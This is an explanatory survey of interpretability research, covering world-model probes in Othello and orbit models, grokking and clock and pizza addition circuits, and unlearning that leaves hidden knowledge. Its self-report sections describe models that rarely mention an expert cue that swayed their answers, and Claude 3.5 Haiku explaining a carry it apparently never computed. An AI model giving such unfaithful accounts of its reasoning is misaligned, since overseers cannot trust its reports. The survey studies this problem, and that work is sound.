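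The board explains only part of what Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of a game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has simpler methods for late positions, when few squares are empty. But changing the board in these positions also changed the moves, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model apparently uses the board alongside another method.

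Smaller models give clearer evidence that a model may not use a board state that probes can read from it. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu trained versions of Othello-GPT with fewer layers. First-layer probes were about as accurate on a one-layer model as on models with four or eight layers. But altering the encoded board state in the one-layer model did not change its moves as expected, whereas a four-layer model responded much like the full model.

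### Random games and tournament games

Vafa and colleagues applied their measures to both of the original Othello models. The table below shows their results alongside the earlier ones from Li and colleagues.

| Measure | Trained on random games | Trained on tournament games |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal top moves (Li and colleagues) | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Lowest error of nonlinear probes (Li and colleagues) | 1.7% | 9.4% |
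| Compression precision (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction recall (Vafa and colleagues) | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Legal games with 10% random detours (Vafa and colleagues) | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The model trained on random games passed all the tests, so for that model the newer measures supported the earlier claim of a world model. The older tests had already detected a difference between the two models, though they gave little idea of its consequences. On those tests, the tournament model chose illegal moves about 500 times as often, and its probes made more than five times as many errors. Vafa and colleagues are therefore not quite right to write that the older tests had shown the two models performing similarly.

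The fault is probably smaller than the compression score of 0.00 suggests. Experts seldom play bad moves, so a model trained on their games will give many legal moves less than 1 per cent probability. The order of past moves may also reveal the players' style, which helps predict their next moves. Neither explanation fits the detour results, where any legal move counts as correct. The tournament model's perfect score of 1.00 without detours may rest on very little evidence, because a model that always plays its top move from the opening position repeats the same game.

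### Floors, ceilings and headroom

Even a random guesser gets some squares of an Othello board right, and somebody who sees the list of moves can do much better without working out which discs changed colour. A probe's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much simpler information would give. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, an October preprint, proposes two reference points. The floor is the score that a predictor can achieve from a chosen set of simple inputs. The ceiling is the score that the full input allows. The difference between them is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

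$$U = \frac{\text{probe score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg calculated floors from three sets of inputs. A square's position and the move number gave an accuracy of 0.62. Adding information about the last four moves raised this to 0.66. Accuracy reached 0.80 with a record of who had placed a disc on each square and how long ago. This last set of inputs describes the board as it would be if discs never changed colour, so the amount by which a probe's accuracy exceeds 0.80 measures how well it captures the flips.

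| Labels | Type of probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

The linear black-and-white probe scored 0.74, lower than a predictor with no access to the model's internals, so its score is no evidence that the model tracks flips. With the relative labels, a linear probe closes nearly all of the gap between that predictor's score and a perfect score, which supports Nanda and colleagues' account.

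Part of the gap between 0.74 and 0.80 arises because the floor of 0.80 used gradient-boosted trees, which can combine inputs in ways that a linear probe can't. When Garg allowed only linear predictors, the floor fell to 0.762, still above the probe's 0.745. To check whether the activations added anything, he trained a linear predictor on both the disc placements and the activations. Its accuracy was no higher than with the placements alone.

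Garg also trained his probes on fewer positions than Li and colleagues did. Their best linear probe was right on almost 80 per cent of squares, slightly above his linear floor, and their best nonlinear probe was right on 98.3 per cent. If the two sets of test positions are comparable, the nonlinear result would recover about 90 per cent of the headroom instead of 45. His 45 per cent is therefore better read as a minimum. The floor is also a minimum, because a predictor that roughly guessed the flips would raise it.

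Without a ceiling, a drop in a probe's score caused by less informative data can be mistaken for a failure of the model. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task in which the right weight for each study depends on a hidden quantity that the model has to infer. When he moved to noisier data, the probe's $R^2$ (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the model was still extracting about the same share of the available information. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 0.78 of the headroom between floor and ceiling before the change and 0.82 after.

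### Floors for other published probes

Garg applied the same method to three well-known claims about language models. For these, he based the floors on fragments of the text, such as short strings of letters. Predicting a city's location from its name takes knowledge of the world, so he could not estimate the ceilings and set them to 1.

| What the probe reads | Floor | Published probes | Do they exceed the floor? |
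|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide ($R^2$) | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 | Yes |
| Location of places in the US ($R^2$) | 0.46 | 0.80 to 0.86 | Yes |
| Location of places in New York City ($R^2$) | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 | Not clearly |
| Truth, after training on other kinds of statement (accuracy) | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.96 to 0.99 | Yes |
| A user's age, gender, education or social status (accuracy) | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.94 to 0.98 | Not clearly |

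Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that Llama-2 represents geography holds at the scale of a country or the world. The spelling of a place's name is a good clue to its location, but the probes closed 63 to 77 per cent of the gap between what spelling alone predicts and a perfect score. Within New York City, borough names and street numbers may account for the probes' whole score. For the release dates of films, songs and books, the probes closed at least 75 per cent of the gap, but for the dates of news headlines the smaller model's probe closed only 21 per cent.

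The support for Marks and Tegmark's claim about truth depends on which statements they used to train and test the probe. When both sets compared two numbers, wording alone predicted truth with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy, so a good probe score was weak evidence. Probes trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations gave stronger evidence, because they still reached 0.97 when wording was no help. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on statements that one number is larger than another was right only 7 per cent of the time on statements that one number is smaller. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so this probe had evidently learned something that reverses when "larger" becomes "smaller".

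Chen and colleagues studied user attributes using conversations in which language models played people of a given age or background. The conversations were designed to be full of clues to these attributes, and a simple classifier based on words and letters did about as well as the probes. Garg rightly concludes that these scores neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user.

### Orbits without Newton's law

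Unlike the taxi study, which tested what a trained model already does, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model learns something new. A model that has learned the laws of planetary motion should easily learn other quantities that depend on those laws.

They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, as lists of the positions of planets and their sun. On new solar systems its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on a small amount of new data, to predict the gravitational force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to

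$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. The model's force predictions were poor. The team used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the predictions followed. On five samples of solar systems it returned five different formulas, three of which did not include distance at all. When they gave a predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

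The five formulas show that the predictions did not follow Newton's law. They are weak evidence that the model applied a different law in each sample, because symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, however noisy.

The study's more general test, the inductive bias probe, is behavioural and, despite its name, doesn't read activations. An inductive bias is a tendency to extrapolate in one way rather than another when data are limited. For a game, researchers randomly label each board position 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a few examples, and check its predictions for new sequences of moves. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the model extrapolates from the board position, it should make the same prediction for two sequences that lead to the same position, and often make different predictions for sequences that lead to different positions.

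A transformer that had learned to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, compared with 0.71 for a transformer with no previous training. It scored 0.62 for distinguishing different boards, compared with 0.84 for the other transformer. By these measures, learning Othello had not given the model a tendency to use the board in new tasks.

This finding need not conflict with the near-perfect results for Othello-GPT, because the experiments tested different things. A model can use the board to choose legal moves and still learn a new task from other features of the sequence. The models may also have differed in quality. The orbit paper gives its models' rate of legal moves as about 90 per cent in one place and nearly 100 per cent in another, while Othello-GPT's was 99.99 per cent.

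Vafa and colleagues suggest that the models group together boards with the same legal moves. As evidence, they fine-tuned Mamba, a model with a different design, to output the whole board. It often got some squares wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board matched those on the real one. These errors are less surprising than they sound, because a model with 99 per cent accuracy on each square would still get only about half of the boards fully correct if its errors were independent.

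### A reply about tokens and memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the orbit model lacked Newton's law and attribute the failure to how the original team set it up. That team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. Before training, the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more related than those for distant bins, so the model has to learn from the data which positions are close together.

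Liu and colleagues tested this with a linear probe on the released model's token vectors. The probe recovered the coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.86, leaving enough error to turn a circular orbit into a fuzzy cloud of points. A model that can't represent distance accurately will have difficulty computing a force that depends on it. However, the model could still encode the coordinates more accurately in a nonlinear form that a linear probe would miss, as the black-and-white labels for Othello illustrate.

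They then studied a simpler problem, a point moving back and forth along a line, to see how the map depends on the number of bins $V$ and the number of training tokens $D$. Their results fit

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, a model with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. Fewer bins give a better map but coarser predictions. Continuous coordinates avoid this problem, but small errors accumulate as the model predicts one position after another. Liu and colleagues reduced this accumulation by adding noise to the positions during training, and continuous coordinates then gave better predictions than bins.

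Liu and colleagues' other change was to limit the model's input to the most recent positions. In Newtonian mechanics, with short enough time steps, a planet's current and previous positions are enough to determine the next one. Given a long history, the transformers had instead fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued along it, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had described orbits before Newton. With the shorter history, Liu and colleagues found representations of force.

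These experiments used idealised orbits of a single planet around a sun of fixed mass, so the model didn't have to learn how force depends on mass. Finding representations of force in a model also doesn't establish that it would pass the fine-tuning test that the original model failed. But the reply does weaken the interpretation that failing the test shows a model has no coherent account of planetary motion, because a model that fits ellipses would predict forces badly and still describe accurately how planets move.

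## Addition in neural networks: when it is learned and by what method

It is easier to find out how a network adds than how it predicts orbits. Small networks can learn addition, and their weights are simple enough for researchers to work out the method. Language models also add, and researchers can ask a model how it did so and compare its answer with evidence from its activations.

### A late jump in test accuracy

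In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs (the test accuracy) stayed low for about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. It then rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Someone who watched only the test accuracy would think the network had memorised its training pairs, learned nothing more for thousands of epochs, and then suddenly discovered how to add.

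To find out what had happened in between, the team first worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle. For some whole number $k$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$, and the network represents this angle by its cosine and sine. The middle of the network combines the two numbers according to the identities

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\,\cos wb - \sin wa\,\sin wb$$

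$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\,\cos wb + \cos wa\,\sin wb$$

The output weights then give each possible answer $c$ a score of

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\,\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\,\sin wc$$

This last step is only a weighted sum, because $\cos wc$ and $\sin wc$ are fixed numbers for each $c$.

The score is highest for the right answer because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is $k(a+b-c)/113$ turns. Since 113 is prime and $k$ is smaller than 113, this is a whole number only if 113 divides $a+b-c$, meaning $c$ is the correct remainder.

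With a modulus of 7, the sum 5 + 4 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2. These are the scores for each possible answer:

| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k = 1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k = 2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | **1.00** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

Both waves peak at 2, but their second-highest scores fall on different answers, so adding them increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Adding waves matters more in the real network, where the modulus is 113 and a single wave puts the right answer ahead of the next by only 0.0015. The network used five waves, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

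Five cosines of this form explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. The team also tested the explanation by ablation, measuring the effect on the loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Deleting all the other frequencies from the output scores lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so those frequencies had been slightly harmful. Removing the ten directions for the five cosines and sines from the activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

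### Restricted and excluded loss

Once they knew the five frequencies, the researchers could look for them at earlier stages of training. The output scores $z$, as a function of the two input numbers, are a sum of waves:

$$z = z_0 + z_{\text{key}} + z_{\text{other}}$$

where $z_0$ is a constant, $z_{\text{key}}$ contains the waves at the five key frequencies, and $z_{\text{other}}$ contains the rest. If $L$ is the loss, the two measures are

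$$L_{\text{restricted}} = L(z_0 + z_{\text{key}}), \qquad L_{\text{excluded}} = L_{\text{train}}(z_0 + z_{\text{other}})$$

A low restricted loss means that the five waves are enough to give the right answers. The excluded loss, which the team calculated on the training pairs, is high if the network needs those waves to give the right answers. Memorised answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing the five waves should have little effect on a network that has only memorised.

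| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | falls suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the training and test losses hardly changed, but the network's answers on the training pairs came to depend on the five waves. The method for adding was therefore forming for about 8,000 epochs before the test accuracy jumped. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explain that noise from the memorised answers masked the general method. During cleanup, weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, removed this noise because the memorised answers needed larger weights than the waves. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks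 did not grok.

The test accuracy was correct throughout, since the network could not add new pairs at epoch 5,000. But it would have been wrong to infer from the flat score that nothing relevant was changing.

The team computed the restricted and excluded losses from output scores, which are behavioural evidence, but learned which waves to look for, and why they mattered, by studying the weights. The sum of the squared weights is more direct evidence from inside the network. It fell during circuit formation and more sharply during cleanup.

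Both measures also require the key frequencies of the finished network, so nobody could have used them to predict the jump during training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general way to predict when grokking will occur, and that their measures are specific to small networks on one task. Other kinds of modular arithmetic may need different measures. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that the number of dominant frequencies was a good sign of progress for addition, but that for multiplication it was better to measure whether the waves were mostly sines or mostly cosines.

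### The clock and the pizza

The clock method adds numbers as angles, the way people work out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that networks with perfect accuracy can use another method. The team trained networks to add modulo 59. One, a standard one-layer transformer, used the clock method. In the other, the team fixed the attention so that it didn't depend on the input. The clock method has to multiply cosines and sines of the two inputs, which input-dependent attention makes possible, so the second network had to use a different method.

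It used the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. If $E_a$ and $E_b$ are their positions, then

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

For a given sum, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The network only has to determine which line the midpoint is closest to, much like finding the slice of a pizza that a piece of pepperoni is on. It does this with absolute values, using the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$ to turn half the summed angle into the whole of it. The two methods give these scores to answer $c$:

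$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

On a 12-hour dial, 10 + 3 and 12 + 1 both make 1. The clock method gives the right answer a score of 1 in both cases. The pizza method gives it 0.97 for 12 + 1 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, because the midpoint of 10 and 3 is close to the centre of the dial. For 1 + 7, as for any other opposite pair, the midpoint is at the centre, so it doesn't determine the sum. Networks solve this by using several circles with different frequencies. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent.

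The researchers developed two measures to tell the methods apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how an output score responds to small changes in each of the two input vectors. The pizza method first adds the vectors, so it responds to both in the same way. The average similarity was 99.4 per cent for the pizza network and 33.4 per cent for the clock network. Distance irrelevance measures how much the right answer's score varies among pairs with the same difference $a-b$, relative to its variation across all pairs. It was 0.17 for the pizza network, whose scores depend mainly on the difference, and 0.85 for the clock network. Distance irrelevance needs only output scores, so a detailed behavioural test can distinguish two networks that can't be told apart by accuracy.

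The team also checked how well each formula fitted the pizza network's output scores with one circle left in place. The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance and the clock formula about 75 per cent. A researcher who knew only the clock method might have accepted 75 per cent as reasonable support for it and put the rest down to noise. The pizza formula's closer fit is evidence that nearly all of the remaining quarter was systematic.

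Many networks may use neither method. Among transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34 per cent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. The cut-off for a circle was strict, so some of the other arrangements may have been nearly circular. Zhong and colleagues also found numbers arranged along lines and more complicated curves, but left the study of these methods for later work.

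Whether the clock and the pizza are different methods also depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders after several divisions. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together leave only one. At that level the two networks use the same method, although only the pizza network has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

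### Testing an explanation by what it can prove

Researchers have also disagreed about how trained networks combine permutations, which is a generalised form of addition. A permutation is a way of reordering things, and five objects have 120 of them. Carrying out one permutation after another always gives another permutation, which the network must name. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that such networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. Stander and colleagues later studied the same kind of network and concluded that its neurons respond to families of permutations called cosets, such as all those that move the first object to the third place.

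In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed a third explanation that includes parts of both. In their explanation, the network represents a permutation by how the permutation shuffles a fixed set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. For each ordered pair of these vectors, the network has a neuron that compares the two.

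To test the explanations, they tried to turn each one into a proof that the network is accurate. Let $f(z)$ be the real network's score for answer $z$, and let $g(z)$ be the score from an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. If $z^*$ is the right answer, the real network must choose it whenever

$$\min_{z \neq z^*}\big[g(z^*) - g(z)\big] \;>\; \max_{z \neq z^*}\big|g(z) - f(z)\big| + g(z^*) - f(z^*)$$

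The left side is the right answer's lead in the idealised network, and the right side is the most by which the real network could reduce that lead. If the lead is 5 and the reduction is at most 3, the right answer still leads by at least 2 in the real network. The real network's accuracy is therefore at least the share of inputs that meet this condition.

A computer can try all 14,400 pairs of permutations in 2.2 seconds, so no proof is needed to find the accuracy of such a small network. The explanation therefore has to make the check faster. Under Wu and colleagues' explanation, the idealised network treats all pairs alike, so checking one pair is enough to find the correct answer's lead over the other answers for every pair. Their proof took 0.75 seconds.

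The team trained 100 networks, all of which had a true accuracy of 100 per cent:

| Basis of the guarantee | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% |
| Coset explanation | 0% |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation, all 100 networks | 50.4% |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation, the 55 networks without known deviations from it | 91.7% |

Their explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks. For about half it guaranteed nothing, and in many of these the team found deviations from the structure they had described, such as missing pairs of vectors. The averages imply that the networks with known deviations, also 45 in number, contributed practically nothing to the overall average of 50.4 per cent. The matrix explanation gave no useful guarantee, because it didn't specify how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

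A failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation. The coset explanation correctly describes individual neurons, and Wu and colleagues accept that their way of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Causal interventions, by contrast, can support a false explanation. Stander and colleagues had used them to support the coset explanation, but Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction from a network for which that explanation couldn't hold. These interventions could therefore pass a network that lacked the mechanism, just as the text-to-SQL test passed a model with no training on schemas. A tight proof doesn't have this problem, because its guarantee is valid even if the explanation behind it is false. But the proof method has so far covered about half of a set of very small networks on one task.

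### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Nobody can read a large language model's method directly from its weights. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, by building a replacement model. The replacement approximates part of the original with 30 million features, many of which respond to something a person can name. The team uses it to draw an attribution graph, which traces the features that contributed to the answer on one prompt.

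For 36 + 59, the graph had two parallel paths. In the first, which estimated the sum, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. In the second, which found the last digit, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5. The model answered 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

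The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and to add through a separate process that it has no insight into.

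The researchers also tested the last-digit feature on academic citations. It responds to some of them because the year of a journal volume is the volume number plus the year before the journal began. For volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model added 36 to 1959 and predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which matches the last digit of 9 + 9 = 18. This is good causal evidence for the last-digit path, since the researchers changed the original model and got the particular digit they expected. But it doesn't test whether the model also represents a carry when it adds 36 and 59.

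Lindsey and colleagues state several limits of their method. The graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. The replacement model reproduces the original imperfectly, and the graphs don't show how attention patterns are computed. Some of the agreement between the graphs and the interventions is automatic, because the intervention method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. The team therefore relies most on changes in the model's output, which don't have this problem.

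These limits make the absence of a carry less certain than the existence of the parallel paths, which both the graph and the intervention support. The team removes minor contributions from its graphs, so a carry feature could be missing for that reason, or because the replacement model failed to capture it. The estimate of 92 must also account for the carry in some form, since the tens digits alone add up to only 80. The steps in the model's reply were a correct way to add 36 and 59, but nothing in the graph corresponds to those steps.

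### Other accounts of addition in language models

A fault in the replacement model could have produced features that the original model doesn't have. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes this less likely, at least for the types of feature involved. It searched the individual neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, without a replacement model, and found the same types, including neurons that track the last digit of the sum.

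*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) describes a method closer to the clock. It reports that GPT-J and two other models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and that layers 14 to 18 of GPT-J turn the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$. This may be compatible with the last-digit features, because the response of a feature that detects sums ending in 5 repeats every ten numbers and so can be built from waves.

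*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's neurons. The same neurons take part in plain sums and in questions about hours, weekdays and months. On one question about what time it will be in a given number of hours, the model's accuracy changed as follows:

| Change to layer 18 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.3% |
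| Only the 28 neurons left active | 78.8% |
| The 28 neurons set to zero | 48.4% |
| Signs of the 28 neurons reversed | 16.7% |

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophical paper, treats this circuit as a reason to expect the model to handle unfamiliar sums, as long as the circuit still controls the output. The table shows that the circuit only partly controls it. Without the 28 neurons, the model still answered almost half of the questions correctly, far more than it would by guessing, so it must have another way to get many of the answers. Even when only the 28 neurons were active in layer 18, all the other layers were still intact.

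The carry has been harder to find. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, and tested whether the units circuit also holds the carry. The researchers took the sum 347 + 231 = 578 and inserted activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units add up to 12. The answer should become 582 if the units circuit holds the carry, or 572 if it holds only the last digit. The results suggested that the model works out carries outside the units circuit.

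*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) tests for carries in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with published versions from several stages of its training. Linear probes could read the carries at every layer. But a probe with access to two digits can compute whether they add up to at least 10, so this result does not by itself show that the model computes the carries.

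Dalton therefore tried to change the carry. In 47 + 25 = 72, switching the carry from 1 to 0 should change the answer to 62 and leave the last digit alone. Steering along the probes' directions didn't work. Activation patching produced the predicted answer in none of 64 test pairs. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap succeeded in one pair for an early version of the model and in eight for the final version. The model may still use carries in a form or place that these interventions missed, but so far the only evidence that it does comes from the probes.

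Working that a model writes before its answer can be part of how it reaches that answer, even if its activations contain no carry that researchers can control. Dalton also let the model write out its working before it answered, then prevented later steps from attending to particular statements. In the final version, blocking a statement about a carry changed the model's predictions more than blocking comparable random statements. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, described its carry after it had answered, so the description can't have contributed to the 95.

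### Checking self-reports against a known cause

A single mistaken description of a sum tells us little about how reliable models' self-reports are in general. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) created many test cases by controlling one cause of the answer. Before each multiple-choice question, the prompt stated that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This made three models choose that option more often, by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models in the study gave the expert's opinion as a reason in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

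The explanations were incomplete, but the expert's opinion might still have influenced them without being mentioned. Eftekharizadeh looked for this influence in the activations. In the most promising case, a direction predicted, with an $R^2$ of 0.95, which option the expert had named, and changing the activations along it affected the explanation more than changing them along a random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 per cent of that effect, so most of the effect was unrelated to the expert's choice. One of the four models passed a test of this kind, though the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the influence is "not established", so it may still exist.

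Another approach is to change something inside a model and test whether the model can report the change. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) did this with eight open models of 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and included sham trials in which nothing had changed, so that a model couldn't score well by always reporting a change. None of the models reported the changes well enough to be useful for detecting them. But *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted the activations for a concept into a model and found that models can sometimes report their own states accurately, though inconsistently.

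That paper requires a self-report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that the report must depend on the state it describes. A model may correctly state that it is a transformer because it learned the sentence in training. The same problem affects experiments with good controls. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes one in which researchers trained models to give random weights to the features of a choice, such as price. The models' reports of these weights correlated with the weights behind their choices at about 0.5, and at about 0.75 after practice on accurate reports. Other models' guesses hardly correlated with the weights, so common sense can't explain the result. But the training may have given the models a stored fact about their preferences, which they could repeat without monitoring how they choose.

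Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, call this fault causal bypass: the report depends on something that merely correlates with the state it describes. They found that ordinary training on correct reports led to it, and that training models to report values the researchers had deliberately altered worked better, particularly on unfamiliar data. The same fault could occur with addition. A model trained on Anthropic's findings might learn to reply that it had estimated 92 and worked out a final 5, which would be more accurate than saying it had carried the 1. Researchers could test whether the reply was grounded by replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 and checking whether the model then reported a final 8.

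## Unlearning: when a model stops answering but the knowledge remains

The cases so far involved claims that a model can do or represent something. A developer may also need to show that a model no longer holds certain information, for example because someone has withdrawn consent to the use of their data or a publisher objects to a model that recites its books. Retraining a large model after every request would cost too much, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, a group of methods that alter a trained model to remove the influence of particular data.

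It is harder to show that a model lacks a fact than that it has one. One correct answer about an obscure person can be good evidence that the model has the fact, but a wrong answer or a refusal is much weaker evidence that the fact is gone, because the model may still hold it in a form that doesn't reach the output.

### The model retrained without the data

Much of this research uses TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about invented authors. Because the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from the benchmark. Researchers train a model on the whole benchmark, then try to make it forget some of the authors. In one version, the material to be forgotten, called the forget set, has 400 questions and answers, a tenth of the total. It includes the fact that a certain author mainly writes historical fiction.

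The usual standard for success is a second model, trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. If someone asks this retrained model for the author's genre, it will guess, and some of its guesses will be right. An unlearned model that never names the right genre therefore doesn't meet this standard either.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines unlearning as exact when it produces the same distribution of models as retraining without the data to be forgotten. The definition compares distributions because training is partly random, so retraining twice gives two different models. The survey adds that many unlearning requests don't identify any training data. If a model learned a skill from thousands of unknown documents, nobody can say which data to leave out when retraining, so the developer has to specify another point of comparison.

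Most practical methods don't directly try to reproduce the retrained model. Gradient difference trains the model to make the forgotten answers less likely while keeping its other answers. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) does much the same, but limits how strongly it trains against the forgotten answers. Other methods teach the model to reply "I don't know", and representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the activations for the forgotten material in a random direction at one layer. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues that suppressing an answer, refusing to give it and overwriting it are different aims from unlearning. Traces of the information in the activations may therefore refute a developer's claim that it is gone, but not the weaker claim that the model refuses to answer.

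### Forgetting in the last layer

Image classifiers offer a simple case of hidden knowledge. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made classifiers forget whole classes of pictures, such as aeroplanes. They then froze each network up to its last layer and trained a linear probe on the activations there, using labelled pictures of every class, including the forgotten one. These are the shares of pictures from the forgotten class that the classifier and the probe labelled correctly:

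| | CIFAR-10, classifier | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, classifier | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Retrained without the class | 0.0% | 77.4% | 0.0% | 85.2% |
| Unlearned with random labels | 0.0% | 92.5% | 0.0% | 79.0% |
| Unlearned with NegGrad+ (a form of gradient difference) | 0.0% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 67.2% |

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the probe scored almost as high on the forgotten class after training on random labels as before, and 15 points higher than it did on the retrained network. That gap suggests that much of the original learning survived. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the probe scored higher on the retrained network than on the original or any unlearned one. This score can't reflect retention, because the retrained network had not been trained on the class. The network had learned features useful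 for pictures in general, and the probe learned the class from its own labelled examples. A high probe score is therefore evidence of retention only where it exceeds the score for a retrained model, just as Garg's probes had to exceed their floors.

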